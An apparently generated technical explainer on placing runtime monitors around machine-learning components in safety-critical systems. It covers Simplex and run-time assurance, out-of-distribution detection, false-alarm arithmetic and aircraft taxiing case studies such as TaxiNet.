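# Where to place runtime monitors in systems with machine-learning components

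## What a runtime monitor is and where it can be placed

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and raises an alarm, or triggers a response, when it classifies the system's behaviour as unsafe or unreliable. Engineers have built monitors into railway signalling, robots and aircraft for decades, under names like safety bag, checker and guardian agent. Most older monitors apply a short rule to quantities that a sensor measures directly, such as the distance to an obstacle. Neural networks make monitoring harder. When a network detects lanes or pedestrians, a designer has to decide whether to put a monitor around that network, between the network and whatever uses its output, or around the whole vehicle. The choice gets harder as networks replace more of the system's components.

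A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, contrasts it with classical software, whose behaviour comes from written instructions. This matters for monitoring because a monitor needs something to check against. An ordinary component has a functional specification, but according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples, and no such set covers every possible input.

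One example is a vehicle whose only learned component is a neural network that turns each image from a forward camera into a steering angle. Conventional software sets the speed and passes the steering command to the wheels. A monitor can raise an alarm about the network's output but cannot steer in its place, so the vehicle also needs a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that the system switches to after an alarm. Here the fallback is to brake to a stop, though another option is to hand control to a person. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

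### The four observation points

A monitor on the network's **input** examines the camera image before the network processes it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version built for images of runways. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, then compares the values with those of the training images. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new image badly, the monitor flags the image as abnormal. Input monitors are good at catching a faulty camera, fog or darkness, and they can act before the network produces an output. But an image of an overturned truck can have ordinary brightness, so a simple monitor may miss it. And since an input monitor never examines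 the steering network, it has no direct evidence of what that network will get wrong. An autoencoder only partly helps, because it may learn different features than the steering network does, even when both are trained on the same images.

The **internal values** are the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute on the way from image to steering angle. One common method records the ranges of these values over the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside them. This provides evidence of how this particular network processed the image, which an input monitor cannot provide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper on landing aircraft by camera, describes a failure that justifies the extra effort, in which an image looks valid and the network gives a confident answer, although the internal features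 it needs for a sound answer are absent. It is hard to choose which layer to watch and how. The best choice varies between data sets, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidelines. The monitor is also fitted to one network, so it must be refitted when the network is retrained.

The rest of the vehicle acts on the network's **output**, here the steering angle. A monitor can reject an angle that jumps from hard left to hard right between two images, or compare the outputs of several networks if the vehicle has the computing power to run them. Many networks also produce a confidence score, but a network can be wrong with high confidence. The bigger weakness is that a plausible output can still be wrong. For example, a steady angle that takes the vehicle gently off the road will pass a test for sudden jumps. A steering network is also always off by some amount, so someone has to choose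 how large an error counts as a failure.

The **system state** includes speed, position and distance from the road edge, ideally measured by sensors other than the camera. Because these quantities bear directly on the hazard, a monitor that reads them can catch trouble from any source, including a gust of wind or a bug in the speed software. However, it can detect a bad steering angle only after the vehicle has begun to move the wrong way, and it does not show which component failed. It also depends on a trustworthy measurement of where the road edge is, and getting one is the main difficulty.

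A component-level monitor assesses the network from its input, internal values or output, while a system-level monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour, such as its distance from the road edge. The two can give different results even when both work correctly. Ferreira and colleagues note that a vision system mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not affect how the vehicle drives, whereas missing a pedestrian can be fatal. A component-level monitor that correctly flags the tree error can therefore cause an unnecessary stop. Conversely, the steering network may work as intended while the vehicle enters a bend too fast. The survey also cites work in which simulations of a complete system exposed safety violations that tests of the network alone had not shown.

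Some monitors sit between these levels. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract, which states the conditions the component requires of its surroundings and what it guarantees when they are met, and checks during operation that the contracts hold. If they do, the properties of the whole system that follow from them also hold. This works well when someone can write the contracts down.

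### Simplex and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for running a component that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha described its principle in a 2001 article as "using simplicity to control complexity", and illustrated it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008).

Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that she has proved correct. The fast program can access the items only through a small verified interface, which lets it rearrange them but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

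Control is harder to check than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead proposes checking whether the command would leave the vehicle in a state that the simple controller can handle. In the example vehicle, the network proposes a steering angle, and the monitor uses the current state to predict where the command would lead. If the braking fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the network and hands control to the braking fallback.

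A monitor must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can always regain control and stay within safe limits. The monitor should switch at the boundary of this region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but which no controller can save. A vehicle heading straight at a wall a distance d away, with maximum braking a, can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v ≤ √(2ad). With braking of 5 metres per second squared and a wall 40 metres away, the limit is 20 metres per second. If the monitor of a vehicle travelling at that speed waits until the wall is 30 metres away, the vehicle hits it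 at 10 metres per second with the brakes fully on. A real monitor has to switch earlier still, to allow for its own delay and for measurement errors.

Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one kind of run-time assurance, in which an untrusted component runs under a trusted monitor that can switch to a trusted fallback. Some designs adjust an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it. In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance. The untrusted component can also be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed no model of the pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

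The fallback can be much less capable than what it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The example vehicle's fallback is even simpler, since it can only stop the vehicle.

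All of this assumes that the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the component they guard. The assumption is reasonable for conventional control. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally simpler to check because it has no performance goals to meet, and that engineers do not have to repeat the check whenever the main controller changes. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must run on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must also design a new switching rule for each use case. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

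### Why learned perception strains the premise

The wall calculation depends on a reliable measurement of the distance to the wall, which a laser can supply. A monitor for the steering network needs the position of the road, and the designers used a camera and a neural network because they had no simple way to find it. If the monitor gets the road's position from the same network, an error in the network affects both the steering and the monitor's check.

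A designer also cannot write a short rule over the pixels. The National Academies ask how one would specify that an image contains a car, and there is no clear answer. Simple sensors avoid the problem only by discarding information. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow down only slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone cannot tell them apart, so a monitor that relies on it has to stop for everything.

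One solution is to narrow the question until a simple method can answer it. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on, does this for obstacles. A classical algorithm processes data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and checks only whether an obstacle is present, without classifying it. The algorithm provably detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so farther obstacles have to be taller. This bound determines a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time, provided the other assumptions hold. If the learned perception misses a dangerous obstacle, the lidar layer overrides it and brings the vehicle to a full stop.

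That guarantee is real but narrow. A painted lane line has no height, so the obstacle detector is of little use for judging whether the vehicle is still in its lane. Bansal and colleagues face the same limit, so their newer design lets the verified layer use lane positions from the learned layer. Certification standards ordinarily forbid this, and they permit it only under stated conditions on how faults can spread between modules.

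The other option is to train the monitor on data too, as with many of the monitors of inputs and internal values described above. Such a monitor can handle images, but it loses the original advantage, because checking it raises much the same difficulties as checking the network. Developers have to measure its coverage in tests instead of proving it. The fallback has a similar problem. A controller that can do more than stop usually needs to know what is around the vehicle, and Ferreira and colleagues observe that designing such a controller without machine learning is often hard. This is a large part of why so many systems fall back on the brakes or a human.

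### Operational domain, training distribution and model scope

If a monitor cannot check directly whether the steering angle is right, it can check whether the network is working under familiar conditions. The literature has three notions of "familiar" that are easy to confuse.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is specified to work, such as daylight, dry weather and country roads with painted lines. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained, so the boundary depends on which images the developers collected. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines model scope as the set of inputs on which a given model is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the right answer. For a steering network, f(x)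 only has to be within an agreed tolerance of Ω(x). Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the ODD and the data stay the same.

Suppose the developers collected all their training images in summer, and in October the vehicle meets a road covered in leaves, in daylight and dry weather. The image is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, and the network may still steer correctly. Now suppose a shadow falls across the lane line on an ordinary summer bend, much like hundreds in the training set, and the network turns the wrong way. That image is inside both the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model's scope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws similar distinctions with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign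 may be inside the ODD but appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up its training.

A component-level monitor needs to detect model scope, but this is the one notion that nobody can check directly in operation, because doing so requires knowing the right answer. Monitors use the ODD and the training distribution as substitutes. Even the ODD can be hard to check. The National Academies point out that if detecting fog takes a learned component, that detector will make errors of its own.

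Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting out-of-distribution inputs substitutes for detecting errors. They took standard sets of small images, mixed in altered images or images from other sources, and counted how many of a classifier's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch, simulating the detector with the true labels. When the added images showed kinds of object absent from the training data, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse when the added images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered. It also rejected correct predictions. One classifier was right on 94 per cent of the original images and on 80 per cent after moderate brightening, so most of the predictions lost by rejecting every brightened image would be correct. The 7 per cent figure comes from small benchmark images and should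 not be applied to a vehicle, but there too, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar-looking ones.

Terminology varies between papers. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD monitor" for monitors that examine the input data, and classify those that read the model's internal values or outputs as monitors of model scope. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" for nearly all of this monitoring.

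### Coverage, false alarms and combined monitors

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations that it detects and averts, so a monitor that recognises every bad steering angle half a second too late for the brakes has poor coverage. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which it raises an alarm. A monitor's coverage can change when the monitored component changes. For most monitors, a stricter threshold raises both coverage and the false-alarm rate, so either figure means little without the other.

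A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per image or per run. If a vehicle's camera takes ten images a second and the monitor raises false alarms on 1 per cent of them, there will be one every ten seconds on average, which is too many for the vehicle to be usable. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) bounds a more useful quantity, the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a run of any length. The monitor reads the system state and tracks a number that should fall on average, such as a robot's distance from its target. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the number will not fall as expected. If the number does fall as expected, the bets cannot gain on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 per cent. The monitor therefore raises its alarm at 100 units. The guarantee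 does not cover how quickly the monitor detects a real problem, which has to be measured by experiment.

Designers rarely use only one monitor, and they usually combine several by raising an alarm if any of them does. The runtime check by Dario and colleagues already works this way, rejecting an image if any of its four measured properties is out of range. If each range excludes 1 per cent of the training images, the four together exclude between 1 and 4 per cent, depending on how much the sets of excluded images overlap.

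The overall false-alarm rate rises quickly as monitors are added. If ten independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probability that none raises an alarm in a safe situation is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, so at least one raises a false alarm in about 9.6 per cent of safe situations. A designer who can tolerate only 1 per cent in total can limit each monitor to 0.1 per cent. This works even if the monitors are not independent, because the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is never more than the sum of their separate chances. However, each monitor then needs a more lenient threshold and will probably miss more hazards.

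Missed hazards follow no such simple rule, because the combined miss rate depends on how often both monitors miss the same hazard. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of hazards and either can trigger braking, the pair misses 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) when their misses are independent. If they miss the same hazards, the pair still misses 20 per cent, and the second monitor adds only false alarms. Requiring both to agree before braking reduces false alarms but increases misses. If these monitors are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, their joint false-alarm rate is 0.01 per cent, but the pair misses 36 per cent of hazards.

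The 4 per cent figure assumes that the two monitors fail independently, which is doubtful until someone has tested both on the same hazards. Two networks that process the same camera image can fail in the same fog, and Bansal and colleagues note that duplicating a component doesn't protect against faults that the copies share. They recommend using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which reduces shared failures but may not eliminate them.

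## Aircraft taxiing: monitors around a single learned component

An experimental Boeing system uses a camera and one neural network, TaxiNet, to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image.

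*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) studies a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its controller is one simple formula, u = tan(−0.74x − 0.44θ), where x and θ are the network's estimates of the cross-track and heading errors and u is the rate of turn. If the estimates show the aircraft to the right of the line, or pointing right, the controller turns it left. Engineers can analyse a formula like this with ordinary methods, so most of the doubt about the system concerns the network.

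Taxiing is a good first case for comparing monitor placements. Several groups have built monitors around TaxiNet or close variants of it, and they chose different observation points. The hazard is also easy to state, which is that the aircraft leaves the paved surface.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM International, a standards body, published F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers aircraft with a "complex function", such as a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. The designer places this function in a Simplex arrangement with a verified safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks, called "recovery functions" in the standard. ASTM adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the other parts use them.

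The standard lets the designer choose between component-level and system-level monitors. The safety monitor may read the complex function's output, the command that leaves the switch, the behaviour of the larger system, or any combination of these. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), who worked on the standard's revision, point out in *ASTM F3269* that a designer can therefore bound the aircraft's behaviour without monitoring the network directly. Designers can also nest the architecture. If a function consists of subsystems A, B and C, each can have its own monitor and fallback, and the whole function can have another set, but two sets must not compete to supply the same output.

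It is stricter about how well engineers must verify the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the surrounding parts need the assurance level required for the job the complex function does. If a steering failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the highest level. Engineers would find it hard to verify a monitor that is itself a neural network to that level.

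ASTM uses "coverage" for a set of operating points, whereas elsewhere in these cases it means a share of hazards. The formula is

D = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of points where engineers have shown that one monitor detects misbehaviour, and each R is the set where they have shown that one recovery function keeps the system safe. Suppose a taxiing aircraft has a GPS monitor, a monitor that finds the painted line in daylight, and brakes that work on any surface except ice. It may then taxi at night with good GPS reception, but not at night beside a building that blocks the signal, and never on ice. Designers must cover these gaps with more monitors and recovery functions, or forbid operation in those conditions.

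When several monitors give conflicting results, an arbitrator must select exactly one source of commands. ASTM requires a priority scheme but does not prescribe one, and Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration as a problem that needs more research. The standard also advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent "chattering", which is rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback.

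### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presented a design for taxiing that follows the 2017 edition of the standard. Collins Aerospace and its partners built it on Boeing's taxiing platform as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The design had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops, because a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a problem.

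Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements over time to work out how far the aircraft has moved sideways. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it also resets the GPS monitor's position.
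- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations. It starts from the best GPS or vision estimate and takes over only when both of those are unavailable.

The order makes sense because errors accumulate when a monitor adds up measurements. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces an error of 18 metres in the same time (½ × 0.01 × 60²). Inertial measurements can therefore bridge a short gap but cannot guide an aircraft down a whole runway.

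A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate, whereas monitors are usually combined so that any one of them can raise the alarm. If the GPS estimate has drifted badly, the selector can use the vision estimate instead, so the drift need not cause a false alarm. But the aircraft then depends on each monitor assessing its own error correctly, because the selector could choose a wrong estimate with high confidence over a correct one.

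The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which also uses braking data and a runway database. The manager evaluates the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Collins generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code meets them. Those proofs cover the decision logic and do not show that a GPS reading is accurate.

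SLOW exists because the estimates are uncertain and stopping has drawbacks. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, which leaves time for the network to improve its estimate and for the monitors to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose an aircraft is 6.5 metres from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards, and the edge is at 8 metres. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and moves 2.2 metres sideways in that distance, which takes it over the edge. At half the speed, it stops in 3.1 metres and moves only 0.5 metres sideways, so it can safely wait for another image before deciding whether to stop.

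A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Cofer uses it to decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, so it helps to return control to the network. This is a sensible use, because Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect monitor of unfamiliar inputs misses some errors and rejects many correct outputs. Here the position monitors still operate if this monitor is wrong, and an unfamiliar image does not have to stop an aircraft that is rolling safely along the line.

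To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained two networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. In the noon run, they commanded SLOW or HALT based on the predicted cross-track error. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work when the network is clearly defective. However, Cofer reported no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so the demonstrations do not show how often the system would fail or stop unnecessarily. A badly trained network is also an easy test in one respect, because it leaves the GPS and inertial monitors unaffected.

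The aircraft still needs the network even though GPS already provides a preferred estimate of its position, partly because a monitor can tolerate larger errors than a controller can. An error of 2 metres is too large for good steering, but a monitor can still detect that an aircraft near the centreline is far from an edge 8 metres away. GPS may also drop out, and the inertial monitor can then guard the aircraft for a while. If accurate GPS were always available, the case for the network would be much weaker.

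Cofer himself asks whether designers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they probably can, because what matters is a distance that sensors other than the camera can measure.

### A guard on the network's internal values

A monitor inside the network can act earlier, before a bad estimate has moved the aircraft. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built one for TaxiNet and calculated its effect on the whole system. Using 5,554 test images, they labelled the network wrong whenever its position estimate was off by more than 1 metre or its heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. A decision-tree method then searched the last three hidden layers for patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the network was wrong. One of these patterns is a rule that combines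 eight conditions on individual neurons. It matched 755 of the images, all of which the network got wrong.

The guard applies the rules with the most matches. On a separate set of 11,108 images, it passed 9,125 and rejected 1,983. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row, it aborts or goes to a fail-safe state. Checking the rules adds little computation because the network already computes the neuron values they use.

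To measure accuracy, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided position into five bands and heading into straight, left and right. Heading accuracy was 76 per cent on the images that passed the guard, compared with 70.0 per cent on all images. Position accuracy was 65.8 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent on all images.

Despite these gains, the guard missed most heading errors. In the published counts, the network put the heading in the wrong band on 3,333 images, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them, or about a third. It also rejected 840 images on which the heading band was right, 7.6 per cent of the whole set. Some of those rejections were probably useful, because the network may have been wrong about the position or badly off within the correct band.

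Whether the improvement matters depends on how the errors affect the aircraft. Nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each answer for each true state. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network answered "straight" on 4,748 images, "left" on 2,139 and "right" on 148, so the model assigns those answers probabilities of 67.5, 30.4 and 2.1 per cent for that state.

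They combined this table with simplified models of the controller and the aircraft, and used a program called PRISM to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. Its state is unsafe if it is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. For example, two mistakes by the network can lead to an unsafe state. The network first misclassifies a straight heading as left, so the controller turns the aircraft right. If the network outputs "left" again, although the aircraft now points right, the controller may turn it further right, past the 35-degree limit.

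Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the results as curves. Recalculating them from the published probabilities gives these figures:

| Moves | Leaves taxiway, no guard | Leaves taxiway, with guard | Turns too far, no guard | Turns too far, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.40% | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | about 21% | about 14% | about 25% | about 13% |

The guard cuts the risk of turning too far roughly in half, though it improves heading accuracy by only six percentage points, because it removes some of the most harmful errors. When the aircraft points right, the network outputs "left" 10.7 per cent of the time without the guard and 4.8 per cent of the time with it. That mistake counts the same as any other in overall accuracy, but in the control loop it turns the aircraft the wrong way.

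The absolute figures should not be applied to a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings and so turns a small error near the edge of a band into a full wrong turn. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) used a finer simulation and found that two imperfect networks both steered satisfactorily because the controller compensated for much of their error. The comparison between the two versions of the model is more informative than either number alone.

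### Ten failures in a row

The model also makes aborting look extremely rare because it treats each image as an independent draw. The guard rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so the modelled chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

Suppose instead that all rejections come from dirt on the lens, so that every image taken through a dirty lens is rejected and no others are. The overall rejection rate is the same as before if the lens is dirty 17.9 per cent of the time. The chance of ten rejections in a row is then also 17.9 per cent, because the first guarantees the other nine. These two cases look the same in a collection of separate images, but their abort rates differ by a factor of about five million.

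Real taxiing lies between the two, probably far from independence. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, the system processes 33 images a second at 5 metres per second, so ten images cover about 1.5 metres of runway in a third of a second. Whatever made the guard reject the first image will usually still be in view. The small abort probability therefore mostly follows from the independence assumption, although Păsăreanu and colleagues take it as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism is effective. Persistent dirt need not be dangerous if the guard notices it, because the aircraft then stops, but the aircraft could stop far more often than the model predicts.

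Independence also matters for steering errors. In the model, the network's chance of being right at each move does not depend on its earlier errors, so the controller can often correct an earlier mistake. But a shadow that the network mistakes for the centreline may cause errors for many moves in a row, in which case the true risk could be higher than the table suggests, with or without the guard.

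Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a fixed distribution of images and a representative, independently drawn sample. They calculated confidence intervals, but only for three moves, because longer calculations exceeded a two-hour limit. These intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for weather or faults missing from those images. A designer who wanted a realistic abort rate would need to test the guard on continuous recordings, including some with a dirty lens.

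In a later keynote, *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu (2024) described working in the opposite direction, starting from the safety requirement for the whole aircraft and deriving the conditions the network's outputs must satisfy for that requirement to hold. A monitor then checks the outputs against those conditions. This is still a component-level monitor, but what counts as an error depends on the aircraft's safety requirement.

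### A detector trained on failures of the whole loop

Gupta and colleagues use training data to account for the system's needs. Their monitor is a second neural network that receives the same camera image as TaxiNet. They trained it to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway if TaxiNet stayed in control, rather than to recognise unusual images or wrong estimates.

That requires knowing which images lead to failure. The researchers divided position and heading into a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states. For each state, they rendered the camera's view in a flight simulator and recorded the steering command that TaxiNet and its controller produced. They used these commands to calculate all the states from which the aircraft would run off the runway within eight seconds. They repeated this for three runways, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies, for a total of twelve conditions.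 They drew 20,000 states from each condition and automatically labelled the images "failure" or "safe", which gave 240,000 training images.

They tested the detector at 5 p.m. on the same three runways and on runways at San Francisco and Newark, two airports absent from the training data. The detector flagged between 90.3 and 97.4 per cent of the images that led to failure, and its overall accuracy was between 89.7 and 98.2 per cent. It did worst at San Francisco on both measures. It learned to flag markings that TaxiNet confuses with the centreline, and it flagged one view near the runway edge by day but not by night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet judge the aircraft's position.

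The comparison with component-level monitoring is the part of the work most relevant to monitor placement. Gupta and colleagues mapped the states in which TaxiNet's error exceeded a threshold, using the aircraft's true position to measure the error. No real monitor could measure the error so exactly, but the map still did not match the map of failures. The aircraft recovered in some states where TaxiNet's error was large and left the runway in some where it was small. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch.

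They also trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and treated disagreement among them as an alarm. In one region all five confidently agreed on wrong answers, as one might fear from copies trained on the same data. Near the middle of the map, they disagreed where no failure followed. The researchers compared these methods using maps and gave no table of detection rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

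Their detector combines component-level and system-level monitoring, because it reads only the network's input but predicts the behaviour of the whole aircraft. A designer therefore has to decide both what a monitor reads and what it predicts. Predicting the behaviour of the whole loop makes the detector depend on every part of it, so if engineers change the controller or the taxiing speed, or retrain TaxiNet, the set of failures changes and they have to recalculate the labels. This is a practical problem because retraining is an obvious use for the failures. Gupta and colleagues tried it, with promising early results, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes a toolkit, VerifAI, that combines searching for failures with retraining.

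The detector makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between safe and failing states, where almost identical images lead to different outcomes. It also handled yellow lines on one test runway poorly because none of the training runways had them.

Each time the detector raised an alarm, the fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. In one test case, the detector recognised over 90 per cent of failure images on the runway, but the complete safety system reduced the share of states that led to failure by only 29 per cent, from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent.

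The gentle fallback probably explains much of the gap. The aircraft needs 500 consecutive alarms to stop from 5 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds because the system processes 25 images a second with the detector running. It covers about 50 metres in that time. Over the eight seconds in which the researchers looked for failures, its speed would fall only to 3 metres per second. Failure is also unavoidable from some states, such as when the aircraft is at the runway's edge and pointing outwards. Firmer braking would presumably avert more failures, but it would also make each false alarm more disruptive.

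### Rules over time and a dirty lens

NASA researchers have tried to write the monitor as explicit rules. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two tools, SYSAI and R2U2. SYSAI is a statistical program that engineers use during development. It runs the taxiing system in a simulator, models when the aircraft stays within its limits, and concentrates further runs near the boundary between success and failure. This saves a good deal of time, since one simulated run takes about three minutes. R2U2 is the monitor on the aircraft. Typically once or ten times a second, it checks rules whose thresholds come from SYSAI's results.

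Many of the rules concern how long something lasts. One raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds. Others allow an out-of-range network output that lasts less than 2 seconds, or limit how many of these brief outputs may occur within 20 seconds. R2U2 can also detect an aircraft weaving from side to side, which no check on a single image could detect. Engineers can easily read and review rules like these, unlike the neuron patterns in the guard by Păsăreanu and colleagues.

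Waiting for an error to persist reduces false alarms but leaves the aircraft less room to recover. At 5 metres per second, the speed limit in one of the rules, an aircraft pointing a steady 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. It would already have left the taxiway that Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled. On the runway in NASA's tests, where the limit was 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the centreline, the alarm would come in time only if the aircraft began within about 3.5 metres of the centreline. The 10-second rule is illustrative, not a certified design, but any rule of this type needs the same calculation.

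Another weakness is that many of the rules use the cross-track and heading errors that the network itself estimates. One rule in the extended version by He and Schumann forbids the aircraft from being near the right edge and still pointing right for more than 10 seconds. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, this rule is satisfied even while the aircraft rolls off the side. He and Schumann add a navigation source such as GPS for some checks, though they treat its measurements as unverified. The Collins monitors are stronger here because they estimate the cross-track error separately from the network.

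SYSAI is more valuable for finding conditions that a simple monitor can check. When He and Schumann varied the time of day, the success rate fell sharply in the afternoon. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and later in the day the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. R2U2 can guard against this by checking the clock and allowing the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The rule is trivial to verify and covers a failure that would be hard to recognise from the network's output. However, it makes the system unavailable for the rest of the day, and the permitted period may still be too long, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

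A dirty lens breaks the independence assumption. To study this case, they placed a black square at different positions in the camera image and measured how well the aircraft stayed on course. The square made no difference in many positions, but it was dangerous near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where they suspect the network looks for the centreline. These regions depend on how the developers trained the network, and nobody could have reliably guessed them in advance.

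A conventional image-processing routine finds any blocked areas. R2U2 compares them with this map and calculates a risk score that gives more weight to dangerous regions. If the score is too high, further rules check that the obstruction persists and that darkness is not the cause. This result and those of the other monitors determine whether the system switches to a fallback. Using the map avoids the many false alarms that would result from stopping the aircraft for any large spot, but still takes dirt into account.

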